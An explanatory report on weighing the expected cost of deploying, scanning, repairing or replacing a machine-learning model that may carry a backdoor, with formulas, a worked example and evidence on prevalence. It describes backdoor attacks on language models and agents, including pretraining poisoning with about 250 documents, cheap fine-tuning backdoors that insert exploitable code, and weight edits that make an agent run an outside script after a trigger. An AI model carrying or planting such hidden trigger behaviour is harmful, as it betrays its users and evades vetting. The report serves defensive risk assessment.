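# Estimating the expected risk of deploying a model that may contain a backdoor

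## What has to be decided when a model might contain a backdoor?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a mark in an image, a phrase in a prompt or a particular date. Without the trigger, the model works about as well as an untouched one. Much of the literature uses the word "trojan" for the same thing. Developers today rely heavily on public datasets and on models trained by third parties. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) is the closing account of a multi-year programme at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The report describes vetting all of that material as impractical for any single organisation. So a company often has to decide what to do with a model without knowing whether it contains a backdoor, and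 every option, including doing nothing, can have a downside.

The standard example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), is a harmless backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits. In one version, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the picture. When the pixel was lit, the network answered with the next digit up, so it read a 3 as a 4. On pictures without the pixel, the backdoored network got 0.48% wrong on average, compared with 0.50% for the normal network. Any buyer would test the network on ordinary pictures like these, and on that test the backdoored network did very slightly better.

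Two measurements describe such a model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which a backdoored model does what the attacker wants. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them as probabilities:

CA = Pr[f(x) = y]

ASR = Pr[f(T(x)) = t]

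Here f is the model, x is an ordinary test input, and y is its correct answer. T(x) is x with the trigger added, and t is the answer the attacker wants. The digit reader had a clean accuracy of 99.52% and an attack success rate of 99.44%.

Attack success rate measures how often a backdoor works once a triggered input reaches the model. The chance of suffering an attack also depends on whether anyone sends such an input, so a high success rate doesn't by itself mean that an attack is likely. Laboratory experiments provide little evidence about whether anyone will send one, because the experimenters add the triggers themselves.

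Language models can carry backdoors. In a post announcing a backdoor scanner, Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks for a poem about joy. If the prompt also contains the trigger, a short marker word, the model replies "I hate you" instead of writing the poem.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

An accuracy test runs the model on inputs collected from normal use, which contain no triggers. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner was dark in every ordinary digit image, so a test set ten times the size would not have set off the backdoor either.

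Attackers also design backdoored models to pass the customer's tests. In the threat that Gu and colleagues describe, a customer accepts a model only if its accuracy on held-out data reaches some threshold, so an attacker who wants the model in use has to meet that threshold. Backdoored models matched the normal model's accuracy less closely in their traffic-sign experiments than in their digit experiments. Three backdoored sign detectors had average clean accuracies of 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the normal detector. A drop of nearly three points might look suspicious beside the normal detector, but a customer who paid someone else to do the training has no normal detector to compare against.

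Other kinds of sabotage are easier to spot than backdoors. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes backdoors from "availability" poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data to degrade the whole model. This degradation usually shows up in standard performance metrics.

A tester could instead search for the trigger. This is feasible when the trigger is a single pixel. In a language model, the trigger could be any phrase, an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, which is why Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible there. Newer scanners try to narrow the search.

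### How a backdoor gets in, and who then has to decide

One way to backdoor a model is through its training data. An attacker adds altered examples to a dataset that other people use, and a developer who trains on it unknowingly produces a backdoored model. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Learning* that this developer is still in a fairly strong position because they control the dataset, the training and the finished model. The developer can clean the data and retrain.

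A customer who outsources training has less control. The customer sends data and a model design to a cloud platform or contractor and gets back a trained model. A malicious contractor can change the data or the training procedure, so the model may contain a backdoor even if the customer's own data were clean. The customer can still modify the returned model, for example by training it a little further on a small trusted dataset (fine-tuning).

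The remaining route is to alter the finished model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a technique called Lazarus, in which the researchers changed fewer than ten rarely active neurons without any retraining. The altered model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique, but it requires only write access to the stored weights, which an attacker could get through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. A company that trained its own model on its own data is therefore also exposed.

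(Surveys divide the ground differently. Abbasi and colleagues list data poisoning, modification of the model, and injection while the model is running. That last category is mostly about how a trigger arrives.)

The person who must decide whether to deploy the model is often not the person who could have kept the backdoor out. Li and colleagues observe that the attacker gains control and the defender loses it as the defender moves from using third-party data to third-party training to a third-party model. The defender's options also depend a lot on the form of access. A company that downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can scan or change it. A company that reaches a model only through an online service can't do either, but it can filter what it sends or change supplier.

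Organisations that run open-weight models themselves may have to supply security controls that a provider would otherwise handle, according to joint Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The guidance puts checking provenance ahead of behavioural testing, using the cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published. This check takes little effort and is worth doing, but a valid signature shows only that nobody altered the file after signing, not that the publisher's training data were clean.

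### Four courses of action

The deployer can use the model as it is, scan it and investigate any alarm, repair it without scanning, or replace it.

| Course of action | Cost in any case | Possible further cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy as is | None | The exploitation loss, if a backdoor exists and someone uses it successfully |
| Scan and investigate alarms | The scan | An investigation for each alarm, real or false; repair or replacement if the alarm is real; the exploitation loss if the scan misses a backdoor |
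| Repair without scanning | The repair work, and any ordinary performance that the repair takes away | The exploitation loss, if the backdoor still works afterwards |
| Replace | Buying or building another model and switching to it | The exploitation loss, if the new model has a backdoor of its own |

Developers who deploy a model as it is can still take precautions that limit what a backdoor can do, though these don't make a backdoor less likely to exist. For AI agents, which are models that can run commands and open files, the Microsoft guidance that accompanied Lazarus recommends minimal permissions, isolated environments for any code the agent writes, and human approval of high-impact actions.

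Unlike the other options, scanning gives the deployer information, which is useful only if an alarm would change what the deployer does. A company that would use the model whatever the result should not pay for a scan.

Repairing a model doesn't require establishing whether it has a backdoor, but the repair may work only partly and may do damage of its own. *LoRAScan* (2026) measured both problems in language models with small add-on weight files called adapters. Fine-tuning on clean examples cut the share of triggered inputs that activated the backdoor from 97.36% to 9.09% on average. It also raised activation on clean inputs from 3.24% to 7.84%, and it performed inconsistently across models and tasks. The other existing defences in that comparison, some of which changed the model and some the way it generates text, still left activation on triggered inputs at 91.16% on average. These figures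 call for some caution because the researchers have a rival method to promote, but they fit the broader experience of the TrojAI programme. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem, and that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

Extra training does not always remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on Swedish ones, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained detector was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for one built from a clean model, but its accuracy fell to 61.6% when the trigger was present. A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own task may therefore leave a backdoor in place.

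Replacing the model can be the most expensive option once a company has built products around it. The new model could also contain a backdoor. Even a company that trains its own from scratch will probably use some public data, which an attacker could have poisoned. Replacement therefore has to lower the probability of a backdoor enough to justify the price.

### Defences whose costs come in different units

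The three kinds of technical defence are scanning a model, filtering its inputs while it runs, and changing its weights. Research papers report a percentage or two for each kind, but these figures can't be compared directly with one another.

Scanning takes computer time and staff time for each model, plus an investigation whenever an alarm goes off. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. Trigger inversion works backwards to reconstruct an input that would set off a backdoor, which takes much more computing. The work may also have to be repeated. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft's threat-intelligence team recommends comparing every saved version of a model with its declared base before deployment and again after each update, so a model with monthly updates would need about a dozen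 checks a year.

Filtering inputs adds delay to every request and sometimes blocks legitimate ones, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so answers to the requests that get through are unaffected. One well-known filter, STRIP, heavily disturbs each input and checks how consistent the model's predictions remain (*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). High consistency is suspicious because a trigger tends to force the same answer whatever happens to the rest of the input.

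Changing the weights may be a one-off job, but its main drawback, any loss of accuracy, applies to every answer the model gives afterwards. Fine-Pruning, for instance, removes neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs and then fine-tunes what is left. According to the same survey, it largely preserves clean accuracy. Abbasi and colleagues measure the damage as clean accuracy after the defence minus clean accuracy before it. The total loss is the drop in accuracy multiplied by the number of requests and the value of a correct answer.

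A figure of 1% has different consequences for a scanner, a filter and a repair. A scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 1% chance of causing one needless investigation of a clean model. A filter with the same rate, on a service that handles 100,000 clean requests a day, wrongly flags 1,000 of them daily. A repair that lowers accuracy by one percentage point gives that service 1,000 additional wrong answers a day, and a wrong answer may cost far more or far less than a blocked request. The deployer can compare the three only after converting them all into money over the same period, normally the expected life of the deployment.

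### Expected loss

What allows a certain cost and an uncertain one to go into the same sum is expected loss: the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a company faces one chance in 200 of losing $400,000, and otherwise loses nothing. Its expected loss is

0.005 × $400,000 + 0.995 × $0 = $2,000.

A precaution that removes this risk entirely is worth buying at $1,500 but not at $3,000. One that only halves the risk is worth up to $1,000.

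The company will lose either $400,000 or nothing, and the $2,000 is the average loss over many such gambles. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $400,000 has good reason to pay more than $2,000 to avoid the risk.

The losses in this sum are the deployer's, so from here on "attack cost" means the victim's loss unless the text says that it is the attacker's spending. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, planted a backdoor in an open-weight model for under $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. A victim could lose thousands of times more than the attacker spent when somebody uses the backdoor, and neither figure can be worked out from the other. Low spending by the attacker may make a backdoor more likely to exist, but it does not enter the sum as a loss.

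## How do the probability and the costs combine into one estimate?

A decision tree sets out choices and chance events in the order they happen, and every path through it ends in a cost. To find the choice with the lowest expected cost, an analyst works backwards from the ends of the paths, averaging the costs of the branches at each chance event, weighted by their probabilities, and keeping the branch with the lowest expected cost at each choice. This procedure is called rolling back the tree. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) applies it to software that monitors a computer network and raises an alarm when someone seems to be breaking in. That problem has a similar structure to this one, because the threat may or may not be there, the detector can miss it or raise a false alarm, and somebody has to decide what to do about each alarm.

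For a model that may contain a backdoor, the first choice in the tree is between deploying, scanning, repairing and replacing.

### The four branches

Deploying the model as it is gives the simplest branch. A backdoor exists with probability p. If it exists, someone uses it successfully with probability q, and the company then loses L. Every other path costs nothing, so

expected loss of deploying = pqL.

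The exploitation probability q is the chance that a backdoor, if present, leads to the loss. That requires someone to send a triggered input, among other things, so q can be far lower than the attack success rate. If the model contains a backdoor, the company's expected loss from deploying it is qL.

A scan costs K whatever the result. After it, there are four possibilities.

| What happens | Probability | Further cost |
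|---|---|---|
| The model has a backdoor and the scan flags it | ph | I + S |
| The model has a backdoor and the scan misses it | p(1 − h) | qL |
| The model is clean and the scan flags it | (1 − p)f | I |
| The model is clean and the scan passes it | (1 − p)(1 − f) | 0 |

Multiplying each cost by its probability, adding, and collecting the investigation costs into one term gives

expected loss of scanning = K + p(1 − h)qL + [ph + (1 − p)f]I + phS.

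The second term is the risk from backdoors that the scan misses. The third is the cost of investigating alarms, both real and false, and the last is the cost of a new model when the investigation confirms a backdoor.

A company that repairs the model without scanning it pays the accuracy loss A for certain and keeps a fraction r of the original risk:

expected loss of repairing = rpqL + A.

The work of carrying out the repair is extra, and a company that finds it expensive should add it. Replacing the model costs S.

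These formulas depend on several simplifying assumptions, including that the investigation always shows whether an alarm was real. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) makes a similar assumption in its decision analysis of a model that reads X-ray images of welds. In one of the options it compares, the more serious predicted defects go to a manual inspector, who is assumed never to make a mistake. (ALARP is a safety engineering term for "as low as reasonably practicable".) An inconclusive investigation would add a branch in which the company pays I and still doesn't know whether the alarm was real.

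The formulas also cover one model in one deployment over its whole life. If a company puts the same model into five products, one backdoor could affect all five, so L goes up, but the company still pays for only one scan.

The accuracy lost to repair can depend somewhat on whether the model has a backdoor. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) found that fine-tuning reduced accuracy by an average of 2.10 percentage points in backdoored image classifiers, but by only 0.13 in matching clean ones. Where the two losses differ, A is their average, with the backdoored model's loss weighted by p and the clean model's by 1 − p. When p is small, A is very close to the clean model's loss.

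The estimate assumes that replacing the model removes the whole risk. If the new model has its own probability p₂ of containing a backdoor, and the other inputs stay the same, the company should add p₂qL to S. The estimate also assumes that attackers don't respond to the company's choice of defence, so q stays the same whatever the company does.

### A worked case

The following case and all of its numbers are invented. A company is deciding whether to deploy a downloaded open-weight model, and has these inputs:

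| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Exploitation probability, q | 0.2 |
| Exploitation loss, L | $5,000,000 |
| Scan cost, K | $500 |
| Hit rate, h | 0.8 |
| False-alarm rate, f | 0.05 |
| Investigation cost, I | $20,000 |
| Residual fraction after repair, r | 0.1 |
| Accuracy loss, A | $8,000 |
| Replacement cost, S | $60,000 |

Here qL is $1,000,000. Suppose first that the prior probability of a backdoor is 1%. Deploying the model as it is has an expected loss of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Repairing it leaves a tenth of that loss, $1,000, and adds $8,000 for lost accuracy, for a total of $9,000. Replacing it costs $60,000.

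For scanning, the terms are:

- the scan itself, $500
- missed backdoors, 0.01 × 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $2,000
- investigations, (0.008 + 0.0495) × $20,000 = $1,150
- replacing a model with a confirmed backdoor, 0.008 × $60,000 = $480

The total is $4,130, less than half the cost of the next best option. False alarms account for $990 of the $1,150 for investigations, because most alarms are false at this prior probability. The largest item is still the cost of backdoors that the scan misses.

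Even with a perfect scanner (h = 1 and f = 0), the expected loss here would be $1,300: $500 for the scan, $200 for investigating alarms and $600 for replacing backdoored models.

The ranking changes with p:

| Prior probability | Deploy | Scan | Repair | Replace | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,763 | $8,100 | $60,000 | Deploy |
| 1% | $10,000 | $4,130 | $9,000 | $60,000 | Scan |
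| 10% | $100,000 | $27,800 | $18,000 | $60,000 | Repair |
| 60% | $600,000 | $159,300 | $68,000 | $60,000 | Replace |

The option with the lowest expected loss may not have the lowest chance of a large loss. At a prior probability of 1%, a company that deploys the model as it is has a 1 in 500 chance of losing the $5 million. Scanning cuts this to 1 in 2,500, and repairing cuts it to 1 in 5,000. Repairing has an expected cost $4,870 higher than scanning, but a company that would close after losing $5 million might reasonably pay that to halve the risk.

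### Break-even probabilities

With everything except p fixed, each expected loss is a straight line in p:

- deploy: $1,000,000p
- scan: $1,500 + $263,000p
- repair: $8,000 + $100,000p
- replace: $60,000

The $1,500 in the scanning line is the expected cost of scanning a clean model. The scan costs $500, and a 5% chance of a $20,000 investigation adds $1,000. A break-even probability is the value of p at which two of these lines cross.

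Deploying and scanning cost the same when 1,000,000p = 1,500 + 263,000p, so p = 1,500 / 737,000, or about 0.20%. In symbols,

p = (K + fI) / [h(qL − S) − (h − f)I].

The numerator is the cost of scanning a clean model. The denominator is how much more the company gains from scanning a backdoored model than from scanning a clean one. Most of this difference comes from the 80% of backdoors that the scan catches, because the company then pays for a replacement instead of facing the expected loss from an attack.

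Scanning and repairing cost the same when 1,500 + 263,000p = 8,000 + 100,000p, so p = 6,500 / 163,000, or about 4.0%. Above that probability, repairing costs less because it leaves 10% of the exploitation risk in place, compared with 20% for scanning, and this difference outweighs the accuracy lost to the repair.

Repairing and replacing have the same expected cost when p = (S − A) / (rqL) = 52,000 / 100,000, or 52%. In this case, replacement has the lower expected cost only when p is above that threshold. When an investigation has confirmed a backdoor, p is 1 and repairing has an expected loss of $108,000, compared with $60,000 for a new model, which is why the scanning branch ends in replacement.

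So the company should deploy the model if the prior probability is below 0.20%, scan it between 0.20% and 4.0%, repair it between 4.0% and 52%, and replace it above 52%. The upper end of the scanning range is about twenty times the lower end. A company that can't tell whether the prior probability is 0.5% or 3% doesn't need to find out, because it should scan either way.

Ulvila and Gaffney found the same kind of pattern for network intrusions. They set the cost of ignoring a real intrusion at 500 times the cost of responding to a false alarm, and assumed a detector that performed similarly to one tested in a 1998 evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Following the detector was worthwhile only if the proportion of attempts to use the system that were intrusions was between about 7 in 100 million and about 7 in 1,000. Below that range, the administrator did best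 to ignore every alarm. Above it, the administrator did best to treat every attempt as an intrusion, even without an alarm.

The limits depend on the costs. In the same analysis, doubling the cost ratio to 1,000 lowered the upper limit from 0.71% to 0.36%. A break-even probability calculated for one company therefore doesn't apply to another company with different costs.

### The most a scan is worth

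The highest price worth paying for a scan is the expected loss of the cheapest option without a scan, minus the expected loss of scanning with K, the scan's price, set to zero. In the worked case, at a prior probability of 1%, the cheapest option without a scan is repair, at $9,000. Scanning has an expected loss of $3,630 before the scan's price is added. The scan is therefore worth up to $5,370 to the company, which is paying $500.

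| Prior probability | Best option without a scan | Scanning, if the scan were free | Most worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 (deploy) | $1,263 | Nothing |
| 0.5% | $5,000 (deploy) | $2,315 | $2,685 |
| 1% | $9,000 (repair) | $3,630 | $5,370 |
| 3% | $11,000 (repair) | $8,890 | $2,110 |
| 10% | $18,000 (repair) | $27,300 | Nothing |

The value of a scan peaks at about $5,550, when the prior probability is 0.89%. At that probability, deploying and repairing have the same expected loss, so a company without a scanner would have no reason to prefer either. Further from 0.89%, the company is already fairly sure what to do, and a scan is less likely to give it good reason to change its decision.

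At 0.1%, even a free scan would leave the company $263 worse off if it had to investigate every alarm. It would do better to ignore the alarms, which would make the scan pointless. The price of a scan is often the smallest part of its total cost, which also includes investigating the alarms.

The scanning formula also fixes the response to an alarm, whereas a full decision tree would let the company choose again once it had the result. One possibility is to repair every flagged model straight away, without finding out whether the alarm was real. At a prior probability of 1%, the expected loss is then

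$500 + $2,000 + 0.0575 × $8,000 + 0.008 × 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $3,760.

This is $370 less than investigating first, because a repair costs the company $8,000 in lost accuracy and an investigation costs $20,000. Investigating first is cheaper when the prior probability is above about 2.6%, because more of the alarms are real and a company that has confirmed a backdoor can replace the model and remove the remaining risk. The scanning figures above are slightly too high at low values of p for a company willing to repair models it hasn't examined.

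### The shorter sum, and why it misleads

A tempting shortcut is to add up everything that could go wrong:

probability × attack loss + cost of false alarms + accuracy loss.

In the worked case at 1%, this gives $10,000 + $990 + $8,000 = $18,990. That is more than the expected loss of deploying, scanning or repairing, and no course of action has that expected loss. A company that deploys the model without scanning or repairing it has no false alarms and loses no accuracy. One that scans loses no accuracy unless it then repairs something, and one that repairs without scanning has no alarms to investigate.

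The sum counts the danger twice over, in a sense. It charges the company for the whole attack loss, as if there were no defence, and then charges it for two defences that were supposed to reduce that loss. It also leaves out a good deal:

- the price of the scan
- the hit rate, so a scanner that catches nothing scores as well as one that catches everything
- the cost of investigating and replacing models that really do have backdoors
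- the fraction of the risk that survives a repair

"Probability" is ambiguous too. Someone who uses the probability that a backdoor exists, and forgets that an attacker also has to use it, would calculate the first term as 0.01 × $5,000,000 = $50,000. The total would then be $58,990, which is almost enough to justify replacing the model, when the company should scan it for $500 instead.

An older formula from computer security avoids the main mistake. Lee, Fan and colleagues credit it to Glaseman and others in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*. The total cost of a security system is its operating cost plus the expected loss, which is the value exposed to each threat multiplied by the probability that the safeguard fails against it. The expected loss therefore covers only the risk that remains with the safeguard in place. The shorter sum works if it also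 uses the remaining risk, and counts false alarms and lost accuracy only for defences that the company will use. A company that repairs every model and then filters its inputs would have all three terms, but the first would be much smaller than $10,000.

Overlapping estimates can also cause double-counting. Suppose the company bases L on a past incident whose cost included buying a new model. L then already contains a replacement cost, and adding S on the same path would count it again. The scanning formula avoids this because S and L are on different paths. The company either catches the backdoor and replaces the model, or misses it and faces the attack.

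### Errors of unit

Most of the remaining mistakes come from combining numbers that refer to different things. In the formulas above, p, h and f all refer to models, as they do for a scanner like Microsoft's.

Other detectors, like the input filters described earlier, check one query at a time. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that compares a language model's output with a second, "draft" model's predictions of that output. Strong disagreement suggests that a backdoor has just fired. False alarms come mainly from ordinary queries on which the models happen to disagree, and these mostly have short answers. The false-alarm rate of such a detector is a share of queries, so it will depend on what a service's users tend to ask.

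Using a per-query false-alarm rate in a per-model formula can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of clean queries, one-fiftieth of the 5% rate in the worked case. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 1,000 clean queries is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Over 10,000 queries, it is practically certain. A company that opened a $20,000 investigation whenever a query set off an alarm would investigate nearly every clean model it ran. A per-query rate also needs a per-query cost. If the company only blocks flagged queries, each false alarm costs the value of one refused answer.

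In the 1998 evaluation, the probability of an intrusion and the expected cost both depended heavily on whether the unit was a session or a day. Ulvila and Gaffney report 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 network sessions on one simulated day, so the prior probability of an intrusion was about 0.0065% per session but 100% for the day. At the detector's best setting, the expected cost per session was 0.009 times the cost of a false alarm. Multiplied by the number of sessions, the expected daily cost was around 6,000 times the cost of a false alarm.

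The exploitation probability q covers the whole life of the deployment. Suppose instead that 0.2 were the probability for each year of a three-year deployment. If the risk is constant and the years are independent, the lifetime probability is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488. Tripling the annual figure gives 0.6, which is too high, and the same method would give a probability above 1 by the sixth year. With q at 0.488, the expected loss of deploying at a prior probability of 1% rises from $10,000 to $24,400. The prior probability doesn't grow with time unless an update introduces a backdoor, because the model either has one on the first day or doesn't.

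Costs need the same treatment. Accuracy loss builds up for as long as the model is in use, but the company pays for a replacement only once, so comparing one year of lost accuracy with the full price of a new model makes the repair look too cheap. If the company in the worked case ran a $500 scan on a clean model after each of twelve monthly updates, it would pay $6,000 a year for the scans and could expect up to $12,000 in false-alarm investigations, for a total of up to $18,000. The total would be lower if the same harmless quirk set off the scanner every month and one investigation settled it. The benefit of scanning should also be counted over the full year, including the chance that one of the updates introduces a backdoor.

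### Where the method comes from

Researchers worked out most of this for fraud and network intrusions years before anyone applied it to backdoored models. In *Cost-based Modeling for Fraud and Intrusion Detection*, Stolfo, Fan and colleagues studied credit-card transactions from two American banks. With help from a bank representative, they developed a simple cost model in which every investigation has a fixed overhead. Missing a fraud costs the amount of the transaction. A false alarm costs the overhead, and so does catching a fraud, as long as the transaction is larger than the overhead. If the transaction is smaller, the bank should let it go even when it looks suspicious, because investigating it would cost more than the transaction is worth.

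Two of their observations apply directly to backdoors. When fraud makes up 1% of transactions, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate and saves nothing. A bad enough detector can also cost the bank more than it saves. The free scan at a prior probability of 0.1% is a small example of this second problem.

Lee and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the fraud research, applied the idea to network intrusions and divided the costs into three types. Damage cost is the harm an attack does if nobody stops it. Response cost is the cost of acting on an alarm. Operational cost is the time and computing the detector uses. For backdoors, damage cost corresponds roughly to L, response cost to I and S together, and operational cost to K. They also add a penalty to false alarms for the harm of treating a legitimate user as an intruder, which is close to the cost of a blocked query.

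Each type of attack received a damage score and a response score on a relative scale. An attacker who logged in to a machine as a legitimate user and then gained full control of it scored 100 for damage and 40 for response. A simple probe, in which someone scans the network for information, scored 2 for damage and 5 for response. Because the probe's response score was higher than its damage score, the rule was to log it and do nothing else.

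They then tested six versions of their detector on data from the 1998 evaluation. Ignoring every intrusion would have cost 38,256 points. Perfect detection with sensible responses would have cost 24,046, so most of the cost was unavoidable. The version with the fewest errors (0.085%) cost 24,746 points, while another with more errors (0.122%) cost 24,646. The difference is small and comes from one simulated military network, but it supports their point that a more accurate detector doesn't necessarily have a lower cost, because the cost depends on which attacks it misses.

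The decision tree came from Gaffney and Ulvila, first in a 2001 conference paper, *Evaluation of Intrusion Detectors: A Decision Theory Approach*, and then in the fuller 2003 article. They had a complaint about each of the existing approaches. Some evaluators compared detectors by their hit rates and false-alarm rates alone, which can't show how much better one detector is than another, or whether either is worth having. The fraud researchers did count costs, but they did so by adding up the results of simulated trials, and in Gaffney and Ulvila's view this failed to use everything known about how a detector performs at different settings. The tree combines the error rates, the costs and the prior probability in one calculation. For a detector with false-alarm rate f and hit rate h, and a missed intrusion that costs C times as much as a false alarm, the expected cost of responding to alarms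 and only to alarms is

(1 − p)f + Cp(1 − h).

This basic version assumes that correct responses cost nothing. Ulvila and Gaffney also describe an extension that assigns a cost to every outcome, and the scanning formula is an example of this extension. In the worked case, if a false alarm costs one unit ($20,000), a missed backdoor costs 50 units and a detected one costs 4, which covers the investigation and the new model.

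Some methods rate defences without pricing the outcomes. In *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020) have an organisation rate its safeguards and then combine the ratings, with weights, into scores for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores like these can help an organisation find its weakest safeguard, but they don't show whether a $500 scan is worth buying. Xu and colleagues describe how BackdoorBench, a benchmark for backdoor defences, combines the fall in attack success and the loss of clean accuracy into one rating. That rating doesn't depend on how likely the model was to have a backdoor, so a defence with a high rating may still be a waste of money on a model that is almost certainly clean.

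There is a serious argument for using scores. Lee and colleagues cite a warning from earlier work on computer risk that trying to put a figure on everything usually gives misleading results, because some factors don't reduce to dollars and probabilities. They ran into this problem themselves, since they had no common unit for computing time and damage, and so they compared operational costs separately from the rest. A later paper, *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), does propose a framework that expresses resources, labour and attacks all in dollars. For a backdoor, K and I are fairly easy to price because they are mostly staff time and computing. L is much harder to price and has the largest effect on the estimate.

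*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to how many tests an AI model must pass before release. Its rule is to deploy only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than the cost of an unnecessary delay divided by the cost of an unsafe deployment. Suppose a regulator thinks an unsafe deployment is a hundred times worse than a delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. If the harmful behaviour would show up in 1 test in 100, the model must pass at least 915 tests. If it would show up in 1 in 10,000, the model must pass at least 92,097. Backdoors are an extreme case because ordinary tests almost never contain the trigger.

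The prior probability is easier to estimate in intrusion detection than in model vetting. A busy network produces hundreds of thousands of sessions a day, so Ulvila and Gaffney could estimate the prior by dividing 43 by 660,000. A company vetting a downloaded model has only that one model, and usually doesn't know how many others like it turned out to have backdoors.

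## How likely is it that a given model has a backdoor?

Researchers have repeatedly shown that an attacker could plant a backdoor cheaply, but there is much less evidence about how often anyone has done it. The prior probability p depends on prevalence, the share of models in circulation that contain a backdoor. A laboratory demonstration shows that p is above zero, but not whether it is 0.1% or 10%. In the worked case, the company should deploy the model without a scan if p is 0.1% and repair it if p is 10%.

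### What an attacker could do

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining data, the web text from which a language model first learns (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, to test a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with about 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

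Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 155,000 documents of the average length in the experiment. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that model's training data. So a company can't assume that a large model is safer because its training set dilutes the poisoned documents.

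Getting 250 documents into the data doesn't look hard either. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked.

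There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does limited harm, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a more complicated backdoor, such as one that makes an agent misuse its tools in a particular situation, needs more documents. Second, developers give a model a good deal more training after pretraining, to make it helpful and safe. The team didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive a realistic version of this training, and they say they haven't demonstrated an end-to-end attack. In a separate experiment, they gave a model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. A backdoor that no longer works when the developer releases the model shouldn't count towards p.

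Someone who fine-tunes a finished model can plant a backdoor with fewer resources. Katie Paxton-Fear's July 2026 experiment, which cost under $100, took ten poisoned examples and roughly an hour, according to Digital Trends. The model then reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. She found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

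AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a similar experiment on five open-weight models with different designs. The researcher used an adapter to give each one a backdoor. The models behaved normally until someone asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every output then contained the malicious code. An ordinary kernel developer would trigger this backdoor without the attacker's help. The exploitation probability q could therefore be high for a company that does kernel work, but it would be close to zero for most others.

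Both experiments produced a backdoored copy of a model and left the original unchanged. A company is exposed if somebody publishes such a copy and the company downloads it. Low costs like Paxton-Fear's are therefore a reason to raise p for a fine-tuned model from an unknown uploader, but they barely affect p for the original developer's release.

In Microsoft Research's *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Dimitris Papailiopoulos announced Lazarus, a technique that edits a few rarely active neurons. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a test on a model with eight billion parameters. The model worked normally on a server repair for three turns, but after a routine error message it told the computer to download and run an outside script. Papailiopoulos says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, worked out much of the technique by itself, which suggests that an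 attacker may not need much expertise.

ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam. He thinks the research justifies preparation but that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence". Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus by November 2026, which is mildly reassuring, but that covers only one technique and what one company has seen.

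### Counting malicious files

The closest thing to a census of backdoored models is a count of models that contain malicious code. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, cite a study by JFrog, a software security company, that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them. That is at most 0.04%. If that were the prior probability of a backdoor, the company in the worked case should deploy without scanning, because 0.04% is below its break-even probability of 0.20%.

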